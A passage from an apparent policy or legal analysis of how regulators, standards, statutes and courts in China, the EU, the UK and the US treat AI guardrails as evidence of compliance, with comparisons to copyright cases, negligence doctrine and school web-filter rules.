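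A provider can also pass by luck. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse has about a one in ten chance of scoring at least 95% on a random sample of 300 such questions. If the provider drew four separate samples and reported the best result, the chance would rise to about one in three.

AI and security companies helped to write the standard. The preface lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek among the drafting organizations, along with security firms such as Qihoo, Topsec and Sangfor, universities and state bodies. It also lists a subsidiary of NetEase. According to Bit Wise, NetEase sells help with this kind of compliance. It advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. The employment lawyers in Edelman's account likewise sold advice about rules that their profession had helped to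 shape. The companies' involvement doesn't prove that they weakened the standard. They know how these systems fail, and the rule against relying on output filters works against firms that sell them.

The best protection against a symbolic pass is the authorities' own testing, which is separate from the standard. GB/T marks a recommended standard, which isn't legally binding in itself. But providers need approval to offer these services to the public, and the authorities get access to a model before its release and test it themselves. Bit Wise therefore describes meeting the draft standard as necessary but not sufficient for approval, and adds that provincial officials often want higher scores than the draft requires. If a firm trained its model on its own 2,000 questions, the model would still be tested on questions the firm hadn't seen.

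However, CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies replace their models quickly. The keyword minimums and the refusal questions also cover only political content and discrimination. A Chinese regulator may therefore know quite precisely how a chatbot handles a banned political topic but very little about other harms, such as whether it pushes borrowers into debt.

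### European standards and the presumption of conformity

Article 40 of the EU's AI Act creates a presumption of conformity for high-risk AI systems, which means that a system meeting a "harmonized" standard is taken to comply with the law until shown otherwise. High-risk systems include those that decide who is creditworthy, but normally not a bank's chatbot that only answers questions about accounts. A standard is harmonized if a European standards body wrote it at the European Commission's request and the Commission listed it in the EU's official journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create the presumption unless the Commission has listed that standard for the purpose.

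The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. If a standard covers cybersecurity and record-keeping, following it is no evidence that the system is accurate. Article 40 also doesn't apply to the Act's banned practices. A bank could follow every harmonized standard for its lending system and still be accused of using an assistant that manipulated a customer into borrowing.

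Whether a guardrail would earn the presumption depends on what the standards require. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds they set in advance, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. A standard could turn these requirements into a maximum miss rate on material resembling the system's real traffic, or it could just require input filtering, as AIUC-1 does. Both standards would create the same legal presumption, but a regulator relying on the second would know only that a filter existed, not how often it failed.

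The timetable affects how much firms will depend on these standards. Under the Digital Omnibus, the amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026, most high-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts or toys apply from August 2, 2028. IDPC's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, an announcement on the site of Malta's data protection authority, describes the delay as a way to help get technical standards in place first. But Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the final text dropped the Commission's proposal to make the dates depend on the standards. The duties will therefore start on the fixed dates even if the standards are late.

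If that happens, a bank will have to decide what adequate testing of a lending system means, probably with help from law firms and vendors that already sell guides and products. By the time an official standard arrives, these practices may be so common that its drafters start from them. But a standard rushed to meet a deadline might simply list whatever products were available.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language model beneath the bank's chatbot, can also use a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The Act lets them rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard exists. This is weaker than a presumption of compliance, but it makes a developer's case easier to present. For the most capable models, the code lists filtering of inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. Under the code, such measures should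 withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, so a guardrail that does can help a developer. The code doesn't directly help the bank, because buying access to a model whose developer signed it doesn't show that the bank set up its own chatbot properly.

### American defences for firms that look for problems

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a firm from liability or penalty if it has taken specified steps. Texas's House Bill 149, in force since January 1, 2026, protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through feedback from others, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. A firm relying on an internal review must also substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. Following NIST's AI risk framework is therefore not enough by itself, although the law has a reputation as a safe harbour for companies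 that do so.

Installing a guardrail doesn't meet that condition, because the firm must have discovered a problem. A guardrail could help if someone reads its log, notices an unusual cluster of blocked messages and investigates. If a bank never checks the log, the product doesn't help it use this defence. On this point the Texas law is better than the rulings Edelman studied, in which a policy could protect an employer even if no problem had been found through it.

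Other parts of the Texas law are so lenient that a firm may hardly need a guardrail. Most of the bans apply only to systems that someone develops or deploys with a forbidden intention, such as inciting people to harm themselves. The bank never intended its assistant to hurt borrowers, so the evening conversations probably wouldn't break the law. A defendant also isn't liable if another person used its system in a forbidden way. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and he must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

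An investigation could still expose an untested guardrail. The attorney general may ask a firm for a description of its monitoring and safeguards, the system's known limitations, and any metrics it uses to evaluate performance. But this doesn't require the firm to have metrics, so a bank that never measured its guardrail's miss rate could truthfully answer that it has no such figure.

Colorado's 2024 AI law was stricter as written, though lawmakers postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. It required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent those systems from discriminating. It presumed they had done so if they carried out a list of duties, including a risk management programme, impact assessments and yearly reviews, but the state could rebut that presumption. A separate defence required a firm both to find and cure its violation and to comply with NIST's framework,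 ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, so a certificate alone would not have been enough.

Under the Colorado law, a chatbot that answers consumers' questions did not count as high-risk if it was subject to an "accepted use policy" banning discriminatory or harmful content, unless it played a substantial part in a decision such as granting a loan. The law didn't require any means of enforcing that policy. A bank could therefore have kept a simple chatbot outside the high-risk rules with a page of terms, whether or not the chatbot had a tested guardrail.

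As introduced, Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would shield developers of the most advanced AI models from liability for certain catastrophes if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Publishing these documents lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. But because the protection depends on publication, a developer whose report accurately described weak safeguards would appear to qualify, just as one with strong safeguards would. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting only developers that had followed their own protocol and tested whether it worked.

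### Safeguards as part of a ban

An EU ban on nudification apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a sexual image, took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers sexual or intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

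Safeguards partly determine which systems are illegal. Paul Weiss describes two kinds of banned system. The first is built to make such material, and guardrails don't make it legal because its purpose is the offence. The second is a general image generator from which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose provider has not put in place "reasonable and adequate safety measures". Two companies could therefore sell the same image model, and only the one without adequate measures would be breaking the ban.

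The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) sets out the same division in the political agreement of May 2026, which also had a part aimed at deployers. The wording Jarovsky quotes from the Act covers the "use" of these systems as well as their sale. Someone who deliberately makes a sexual image of a colleague presumably can't defend themselves by citing the filter they bypassed.

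The standard for safeguards changed as the law took shape. Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update* reports that the European Parliament's earlier text exempted developers and users who had implemented "effective" safety measures to prevent such content. Effectiveness depends on results, while the later wording, "reasonable and adequate", leaves more room to consider what a company could have been expected to do, given the cost and the state of the technology. A provider whose filter failed could have trouble calling it effective but might still argue that it was reasonable. The word "adequate" limits that argument, since it is difficult to call a filter adequate if it fails most of the time.

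There is a case for the softer wording. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, argues that companies with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when a third party misuses or jailbreaks their systems, as long as those systems don't explicitly facilitate such images. It worries especially about open-source AI, because developers lose control of a model once others have downloaded it. Since every filter misses something, a rule that demanded perfection would ban nearly all general image generators. The danger is that regulators could come to treat a safeguard as appropriate just because a company has installed it.

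The word "reproducible" may limit that slide, because people can test for it. Suppose the bank lets customers design their own payment cards with an image generator, and its guardrail stops 99% of attempts to undress a person in a photograph. If attempts succeed or fail independently, a user who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one such image. If the guardrail stops only 90%, 20 attempts give an 88% chance. Whether one success in 100 attempts counts as "reproducible" is a legal question, but an authority could at least start from a measured rate.

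An authority can test a system with photographs of adults who agree to take part, but it generally can't try to produce child abuse material to see whether a filter stops it, because making the material is a crime in most places unless the law gives testers special permission. For that half of the ban, regulators may have to rely more on indirect evidence, such as what the developer removed from the training data and how its filter handles harmless stand-ins.

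The ban sets no numerical standard for adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports "safe prompt design or abuse detection" as examples. Both are features that a vendor can sell and a provider can list. A company could treat them as a checklist, instruct its model to refuse sexual requests, turn on a detector, and assume it had complied.

The official interpretation is still open. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Vendors and AI companies can use the consultation to propose their own products and practices as examples of adequate measures, and groups that represent victims can comment too. Guidelines can't fully settle the interpretation, though. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines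 on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* described its guidance on the Act's earlier bans as non-binding and left authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that lawmakers rushed the new bans and added them through the wrong process, even though the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. A slower process might have produced a clearer test of whether safeguards are adequate, but it would also have left the apps on sale for longer. Until there is a ruling, an image company's safest course is to keep evidence of how often its safeguards fail, because proof that a detector was running will not show they are adequate if someone can still make a banned image on demand.

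### Responsibility that stays with the bank

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a statement about AI companies and AI agents on October 8, 2026. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). He also warned of the risks these systems pose "if the guardrails aren't fit for purpose". *Companies responsible for decisions made by ‘autonomous’ AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) summarizes the message as a warning that companies remain responsible for personal data even when the technology acts by itself.

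If the bank's assistant reveals one customer's balance to another, the bank can't defend itself by saying that the assistant decided to do it. Proof that the bank bought a guardrail isn't enough either. The same applies if the leak followed an automatic vendor update that weakened the personal data filter.

Article 32 of the UK GDPR requires organizations to take security measures appropriate to the risk, and a working guardrail can still be one of them. Where appropriate, the measures should include a process for regularly testing whether they are effective. The regulator also considers an organization's technical measures when it sets a fine. A bank that tested its guardrail in every language its customers use, found a weakness and fixed it would be in a much better position than one that kept the default settings, even if both leaked the same data.

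The ICO expects something similar of the companies that develop large AI models. One of its four requirements, according to Poireault, is that they show they have safeguards that "materially reduce risk". A company can't show this just by counting blocked messages, because it needs to compare the risk with and without the safeguard.

The easiest way to reduce some risks is to give the agent less power. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* reports the ICO's view that organizations can control what an agent may do and what information it can reach. If the bank's assistant has no access to other customers' accounts, it can't leak them, however badly the filter performs. An auditor can also verify this restriction more easily than the filter's miss rate. An installed feature is much better evidence of compliance when it makes a harm impossible rather than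 just less likely. The ICO's own report on agents, *Innovation opportunities*, says that agents must never take actions that break the law and calls data protection compliance "a minimum threshold" for both developers and deployers.

The ICO's position could become more specific and perhaps more like a checklist. In October it opened a 37-page call for evidence on AI agents. Nothing in the document is binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO would take into account when enforcing the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Rijo later counted 30 requests for evidence (2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). Eight concern transparency, and only three concern fairness and limits on the purposes for which organizations use data. The requests include some about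 keeping one user's data apart from another's, records that reveal tampering, and summaries of what an agent did and with whose data.

A vendor could turn several of these into product features within weeks, and a future code might list them. That wouldn't necessarily be bad, because a record that nobody can secretly alter would let an investigator reconstruct the conversation in which the assistant leaked a balance, which Bedrock's default logs may not allow. But such a record helps customers only if someone reads it. The small number of questions on fairness is more worrying, because even a perfect log of each conversation won't reveal unequal treatment unless someone compares customers. The ICO acknowledges that "policy alone" can't solve many of the problems with agents.

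### Why a small regulator might still count features

The ICO's supervision of model developers shows how much work it takes to check more than a company's paperwork. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data. After two years of scrutiny, ten had made or promised changes. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot. No regulator can give that much attention to each of the thousands of organizations that deploy chatbots.

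Suppose a regulator supervises 2,000 firms with ten inspectors, who together work 15,000 hours a year. If it takes two hours to confirm that a firm has a guardrail and read its settings, the inspectors can check every firm in 4,000 hours. If a proper test takes 80 hours, they can instead spend the year testing 187 firms, or about 9%. They could also check every firm's settings and use the remaining 11,000 hours to test 137 of them.

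Checking features has advantages besides speed. Inspectors can easily prove that a guardrail is missing, while a firm can dispute a measured miss rate by challenging the choice of test questions or the definition of harm. Firms also know in advance what an inspector will look for, which matters to a credit union with no AI specialist. Inspectors are also more likely to treat firms consistently if they check a settings page.

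Checking whether a firm has a guardrail works best for finding firms that have done nothing. If nearly every careful firm has one, lacking it is strong evidence of carelessness, though having it proves little. A regulator can therefore use this quick check to decide which firms to investigate, but problems arise when officials under pressure to close cases also use it to decide which firms have complied.

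The Chinese system avoids part of this problem by requiring providers to pass a government test before they offer a service to the public. That is practical when a service needs approval before launch, but a government that licenses chatbots can also decide what they are allowed to say. A regulator without licensing powers has to choose which firms to test. In the example, testing 137 firms at random would reach each one about once every 15 years, which would deter few banks. The regulator would do better to pick firms by risk, as the ICO did, and to keep some random tests so that even a firm with tidy settings and few complaints might be tested.

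## How courts treat guardrails as evidence

If a customer sues the bank over something its chatbot wrote, the bank's lawyers will probably tell the judge about the chatbot's guardrail. The judge could mention it (reference), weigh it as evidence (relevance), or rely on it without examining whether it works (deference), as judges did with employers' policies. AI companies' safeguards have started to appear in court documents. Developers built most of these safeguards into their own models and chatbots, so the cases are only indirect evidence about a product that a bank buys. There are also too few cases to show a trend.

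### A filter that nobody disputed

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, for copying their books to train its language models. Anthropic relied on fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that the training was fair use but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not.

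Alsup assumed, as the authors argued, that the models had memorized the books almost word for word and could have reproduced them. Software kept those copies from the public by filtering what users typed and what they got back. He wrote that Anthropic had added it to ensure that "no infringing output ever reached the users". He described the filter without giving a failure rate or mentioning any test.

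This is deference by Edelman's definition, but Alsup had a good reason for it. Judges normally decide the disputes that the parties bring them, and the plaintiffs never claimed that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy. Alsup's description of the filter even cites their own expert. He added that if users had received infringing text, the plaintiffs "would have a different case", which they could still bring. His ruling therefore doesn't protect a filter that is later found to let infringing text through, but it does show how a safeguard can go unexamined in a lawsuit when the other side has no reason to challenge it.

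Alsup compared Claude's filter to the limits Google puts on how much of a book its search tool will show. The federal appeals court that approved those limits in 2015 had something close to an outcome test. Researchers working for the authors suing Google had spent weeks running searches and never recovered as much as 16% of a book. Alsup's discussion of the filter contains no comparable figure.

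The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) then told clients in a legal alert that Claude had "filtering mechanisms which prevented infringement". This fairly summarizes what Alsup assumed, but a client could easily read it as a finding that the filter works.

### Fifty words from a novel

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled on a similar claim by thirteen authors against Meta. Meta had given its Llama models extra training, which it called "mitigations", to stop them from repeating memorized text. Unlike a guardrail product, this training changes the model itself.

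Chhabria wrote that the mitigations "appear to have been successful", and he had evidence from both sides. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model repeat its training data, and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. The authors' expert got 50 words and punctuation marks in 60% of tests from the Llama model that repeated the most text, but testified that it could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. This is an example of relevance, because Chhabria examined the safeguard and found it good enough.

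How serious the 60% result is depends on what counts as a failure. The model most prone to repeating text repeated 50 words most of the time, but it never let people read a book without buying it. Chhabria cared about whether people could avoid buying the book, because fair use depends heavily on whether the copy could replace the original in the market. Fifty words could be the whole chorus of a song, though they are a trivial part of a novel.

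The tests also don't show that the mitigations caused the results, since Chhabria reported no comparison of Llama with and without them. This hardly mattered for his purposes, because he only needed to know what users could get out of the model.

The U.S. Copyright Office's short case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, states the finding that Llama "did not regurgitate any works" but omits the 50-word and 60% figures.

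The Office took a more careful line in its May 2025 report on AI training. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) summarizes the Office's overall view: some training may qualify as fair use and some may not. The Office reasoned that copying entire works may count less heavily against a developer if guardrails effectively limit how much of those works the model can output. The value of guardrails therefore depends on whether they work. The report doesn't bind courts, and a judge who cites it still has to decide what evidence of effectiveness to ask for.

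Appeals courts have not filled that gap. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, the parties in *Bartz* settled, and no one immediately appealed the fair use ruling in *Kadrey*, where a trial was scheduled on other issues. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the first American appellate ruling on AI training and fair use came in September 2026. It went against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing search tool. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court also stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, so the ruling gives little guidance on output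 filters.

### When the guardrail becomes evidence against its owner

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, eight music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. They asked for an order that would, among other things, make Anthropic keep its existing guardrails while the case continued. The two sides settled that point in a stipulation, an agreement that the judge signed. The *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) describes the guardrails as measures by which "Anthropic asserts that it seeks to prevent infringing outputs". This is only reference, because Judge Eumi Lee made no finding about whether the guardrails worked.

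The agreement is still more demanding than many compliance structures. The publishers, who have a strong interest in finding failures, can notify Anthropic at any time that the guardrails are failing. Anthropic must then investigate and explain in writing how and when it will fix the problem, or state plainly that it won't. The publishers can also ask the court to enforce the agreement.

The agreement lets Anthropic change its guardrails as long as the changes don't "materially diminish the efficacy" of the guardrails. Its weak point is that it records no baseline miss rate to compare later rates with. Suppose the guardrails stopped 95% of requests for lyrics when Lee signed the agreement and 85% a year later. The publishers would have trouble proving the decline unless somebody had measured both rates.

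In March 2025 Lee refused the rest of the order the publishers had asked for. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports that she found no irreparable harm because Anthropic could pay damages later. She also dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for users' infringement, partly because the publishers had not shown that Anthropic knew of any, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). But she let the publishers amend their complaint, and they then used the guardrails to show what Anthropic knew.

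A company is liable for contributory infringement if it knows about someone else's infringement and induces or materially contributes to it. The publishers alleged that Anthropic had adopted guardrails after detecting specific infringing outputs, collected users' prompts and Claude's answers to improve the guardrails, learned of each prompt that triggered one, and studied cases in which they failed. In the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), Lee accepted that these allegations, if true, supported an inference that Anthropic knew of specific infringements, so here the guardrails helped the publishers' case. Anthropic called the allegations "not true", but on a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume that a complaint's factual allegations are true.

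Some of the publishers' allegations support the inference better than others. A blocked request shows that someone asked for lyrics, but not that Claude provided them. A company that studies its guardrails' failures, however, has seen the infringing text. Loeb & Loeb nevertheless summarized the argument for other lawyers as the guardrails having "alerted Anthropic to Claude's output of copyrighted materials". Lawyers who read Ballard Spahr's alert a few months earlier would have learned that a filter helps the defence, whereas Loeb & Loeb's summary indicates that it can also help the plaintiff.

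A cautious company could conclude that it is safer not to look. The bank already has a version of this choice, since Bedrock stores no conversations by default. Without stored conversations, the bank has fewer embarrassing records to hand over in a lawsuit, but also less evidence that its guardrail worked. But deliberate ignorance has risks too. In the case, Anthropic itself treated being "willfully blind" to infringement as an alternative to knowing about it. Under a precedent that Lee cited, an online service can be liable if it knows of specific infringing material, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and keeps providing access anyway. As guardrail products become cheaper and easier to install, a judge could more easily consider one a simple measure.

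The main dispute in *Concord* is over both training and outputs. In March 2026, the publishers asked for a ruling covering 499 songs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). In its April reply motion, Anthropic argued that users, not the company, cause any outputs of lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). Judge Lee heard arguments on October 21 but did not rule (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026).

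At that hearing she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. If she rules that way, letting a mash-up through will not count as a miss, so a guardrail's miss rate will depend partly on her decision. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs in dispute. Her frustration suggests that she doesn't intend to accept either side's description of Claude's outputs without checking it.

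### When a chatbot harms its user

In lawsuits over harm to users, plaintiffs are usually the first to bring up safeguards, arguing that they were missing or weak. Most of what follows comes from such claims, which no court has found to be true.

Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including that the app was defectively designed because, for example, it didn't confirm users' ages. The missing safeguards were relevant, but the judge was deciding only whether Garcia had a case to argue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, without a ruling on whether better safeguards would have saved Garcia's son.

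The AI Beacon, a tracker of AI lawsuits, lists *Raine v. OpenAI* among four California cases about defective design or wrongful death. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that its moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations. If so, the system detected the danger without stopping the chat, as a bank's guardrail would in detect mode. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had pointed him to help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

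The parents cite the safeguards to show what OpenAI could have known, while OpenAI cites the same safeguards to show that it tried and that the user was partly responsible. Employers made a similar argument about employees who had never used the grievance procedure. The argument is reasonable when someone works hard to defeat a protection meant for other people, but much weaker when the safeguard was meant to protect people like the one who got around it. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which makes such a failure harder to treat as a surprise.

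*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains why surprise is generally a poor defence. Courts ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact way it happened. A bank that knows chatbots sometimes give bad financial advice therefore can't escape liability just because nobody predicted the particular sentence that misled a customer.

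State governments also argue that companies overstated how safe their products were. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". California sued separately on November 16. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and made misleading public statements about safety. These are all allegations so far, and there is no court assessment of the safeguards to classify.

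If the states can win on such claims, advertising a guardrail could create liability. A bank that tells customers its assistant has "advanced AI safeguards" invites scrutiny of whether the safeguards work, and could be worse off than a competitor that had the same product but promised nothing. The phrase "industry-leading" compares OpenAI with other companies, so it could be accurate even if the whole industry's protections were poor.

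### Tugboats with broken radios

Courts have dealt with poor industry standards in negligence cases. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and that failure causes harm. Other companies' practices are evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but they aren't conclusive.

In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats were towing coal barges along the east coast in 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts would have warned the captains to take shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful devices and that courts must decide what care requires.

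Both tugs had radios, although people usually cite the case for its point about custom. The radios belonged to the captains, the owner did not supervise them, and they weren't working. Hand gave no credit for their presence. A court that followed his reasoning closely would give a bank little credit for a guardrail that couldn't read its customers' language.

If most banks use a guardrail product, that custom could affect a negligence case in two ways. A customer can cite a bank's failure to use one as evidence of carelessness, so having one starts to become a minimum duty. A bank that uses one can cite it as a partial defence. Under *Hooper*, neither argument is conclusive. A statutory safe harbour, by contrast, can protect a firm however the judge views its conduct.

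Hand later wrote the weighing of precautions as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a guardrail costs the bank $50,000 a year and prevents an expected $200,000 of customer losses. Going without one is negligent. Now suppose that testing the guardrail in Polish and fixing any fault would cost $10,000, and that there is a 10% chance the test would reveal a gap that would otherwise cost customers $300,000. The expected saving is $30,000, so skipping the test is negligent too. The reasoning that would require a bank to install a guardrail would often require it to test the guardrail as well.

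*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, is closer to the bank's situation than the cases against developers, because Air Canada was using a chatbot to serve its customers. The chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares. Blycha and colleagues note that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. Guardrails played no part in the decision, but a judge applying the same standard could ask what a guardrail caught.

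Judges could still come to defer to industry custom. Proving that thousands of companies use a product is easier than proving its miss rate, and many plaintiffs can't afford an expert to run tests. Deference also has a precedent in medical malpractice cases, where American courts have traditionally let the profession's customs largely define reasonable care because judges and juries know little about medicine. If courts came to see AI deployment as a similar specialty, a bank that followed its vendor's recommended settings would have a strong defence even if those settings worked badly. The analogy is poor at present, since a vendor's settings aren't backed by anything like a doctor's training, licensing and professional discipline.

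Causation gives the parties another reason to measure guardrails' miss rates, and a bank that never bought a guardrail might have the strongest reason to prove them in court. A customer who sues the bank for having no guardrail normally has to show that one would probably have prevented the loss. The bank could answer that the popular products would have missed the message anyway, and cite evidence such as Kang and colleagues' finding that Azure AI Content Safety caught none of the unsafe finance messages in their test.

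## Earlier compliance products: web filters, accessibility widgets, consent banners and security certificates

Courts have ruled on few AI guardrails, but regulators have dealt with other purchased compliance products for about 25 years. American schools and libraries install web filters to qualify for cheaper internet access. Businesses buy widgets that are supposed to make their websites usable by disabled people, and banners that ask visitors to agree to tracking. British organizations can earn a certificate for basic computer security. The four products have had very different receptions.

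| Product | What the law asks for | What the customer gets | What officials have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web filter (US schools and libraries) | A filter against obscene images, in return for cheaper internet | Software that sorts websites into categories and blocks some of them | Mainly a signed certificate and the documents behind it |
| Accessibility widget (US) | Equal treatment of disabled customers | Code that tries to repair a website automatically | Whether the vendor's advertising was true |
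| Consent banner (EU and UK) | Freely given consent before tracking | A pop-up with adjustable buttons and wording | Whether refusing is as easy as accepting |
| Cyber Essentials certificate (UK) | Nothing specific, though some government contracts require it | Confirmation that five basic security controls are in place | Answers to a questionnaire or, at the higher level, the computers themselves |

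### A box that takes a minute to tick

The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), a US law enacted in December 2000, applies to schools and libraries that get federal discounts on internet access through the E-rate programme. To keep the discounts, they must have a filter that blocks obscene images and child pornography, as well as images "harmful to minors" when a minor is using the computer. They must also adopt an internet safety policy and hold a public meeting about it.

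The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the programme, had 120 days to put rules in place, and published them as *Federal-State Joint Board on Universal Service* (2001). Administrators would certify compliance on a form they already had to file. In its official summary, the FCC estimated that ticking the extra box would take no more than a minute. Some commenters objected that preparing to certify would take much longer, and the FCC answered that the law, not its rules, imposed this burden.

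Some groups asked the FCC to make schools certify that their filters were effective. The FCC refused because the statute didn't require this and it wanted to minimize the burden on schools and libraries. Others proposed that schools report how often the filter succeeded, how often it failed and how often it blocked appropriate material, which would have been a step towards measuring miss and false alarm rates. Opponents replied that collecting these counts would be burdensome and might violate students' privacy. The FCC rejected this proposal too because the law didn't require it.

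The FCC expected to look beyond a certificate "rarely, if ever". It said schools already had good reasons to comply, since they would otherwise lose their discounts and worry parents. But a school loses its discounts only if somebody discovers the problem, and parents can't worry about a filter's performance if they know nothing about it. In the same order, the FCC declined to make schools tell the public which vendor they used or how to complain.

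The judges in Edelman's research deferred to employers' structures case by case, but the FCC wrote deference into the rules before any school had filed a certificate.

A large majority of commenters were concerned that no available filter could block everything CIPA covers, so a school that certified its filter as effective might have been making a false statement. The FCC presumed that Congress did not want to punish schools that acted reasonably and in good faith. That is a fair reason not to require perfect filters, but it is not a reason to avoid measuring how well they work. A school could have reported that its filter missed 12 of 100 test pages without promising that it would miss none.

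Testing would also have been a modest burden for each school, even if the national total sounds like a lot for a regulator to impose. About 83,700 schools and 9,000 libraries received discounts in the year from July 1999. If each spent one minute on the certificate, the total would be 1,545 hours. If each spent an hour on testing, it would be 92,700 hours.

### What auditors ask for

The tick box survived. A paperwork filing by the FCC (2025) describes schools and libraries certifying CIPA compliance on the same form.

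Some E-rate applicants get audited. The Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), the nonprofit that runs E-rate for the FCC, tells applicants what to keep as proof. Its *Document Retention* lists items including the safety policy, evidence that the school adopted it, and records of the public notice or meeting. A school could produce all of these without knowing what its filter blocks.

USAC's *SL Audit Briefing Book* (2020) contains an audit of Diego Hills Central, a charter school in San Diego. To check compliance with CIPA, the accounting firm KPMG evaluated the school's safety policy and learned how the school communicated and administered it. The listed procedures don't include a test of the web filter. KPMG did recalculate the school's phone reimbursement, and found that the school had used the wrong formula and claimed $593 too much.

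Another audit in the same collection shows that a missing filter, or at least missing proof of one, can lead to a finding. Cheder Menachem, a private school in New Jersey with a little over 50 students, had a policy that left out required elements and couldn't document that a filter was in use in the 2016 funding year. USAC valued the finding at $53,567 but recommended no separate recovery because the money overlapped with another finding. USAC's *Common Audit Findings* also includes cases where a school or library certified its compliance but wasn't using its filter.

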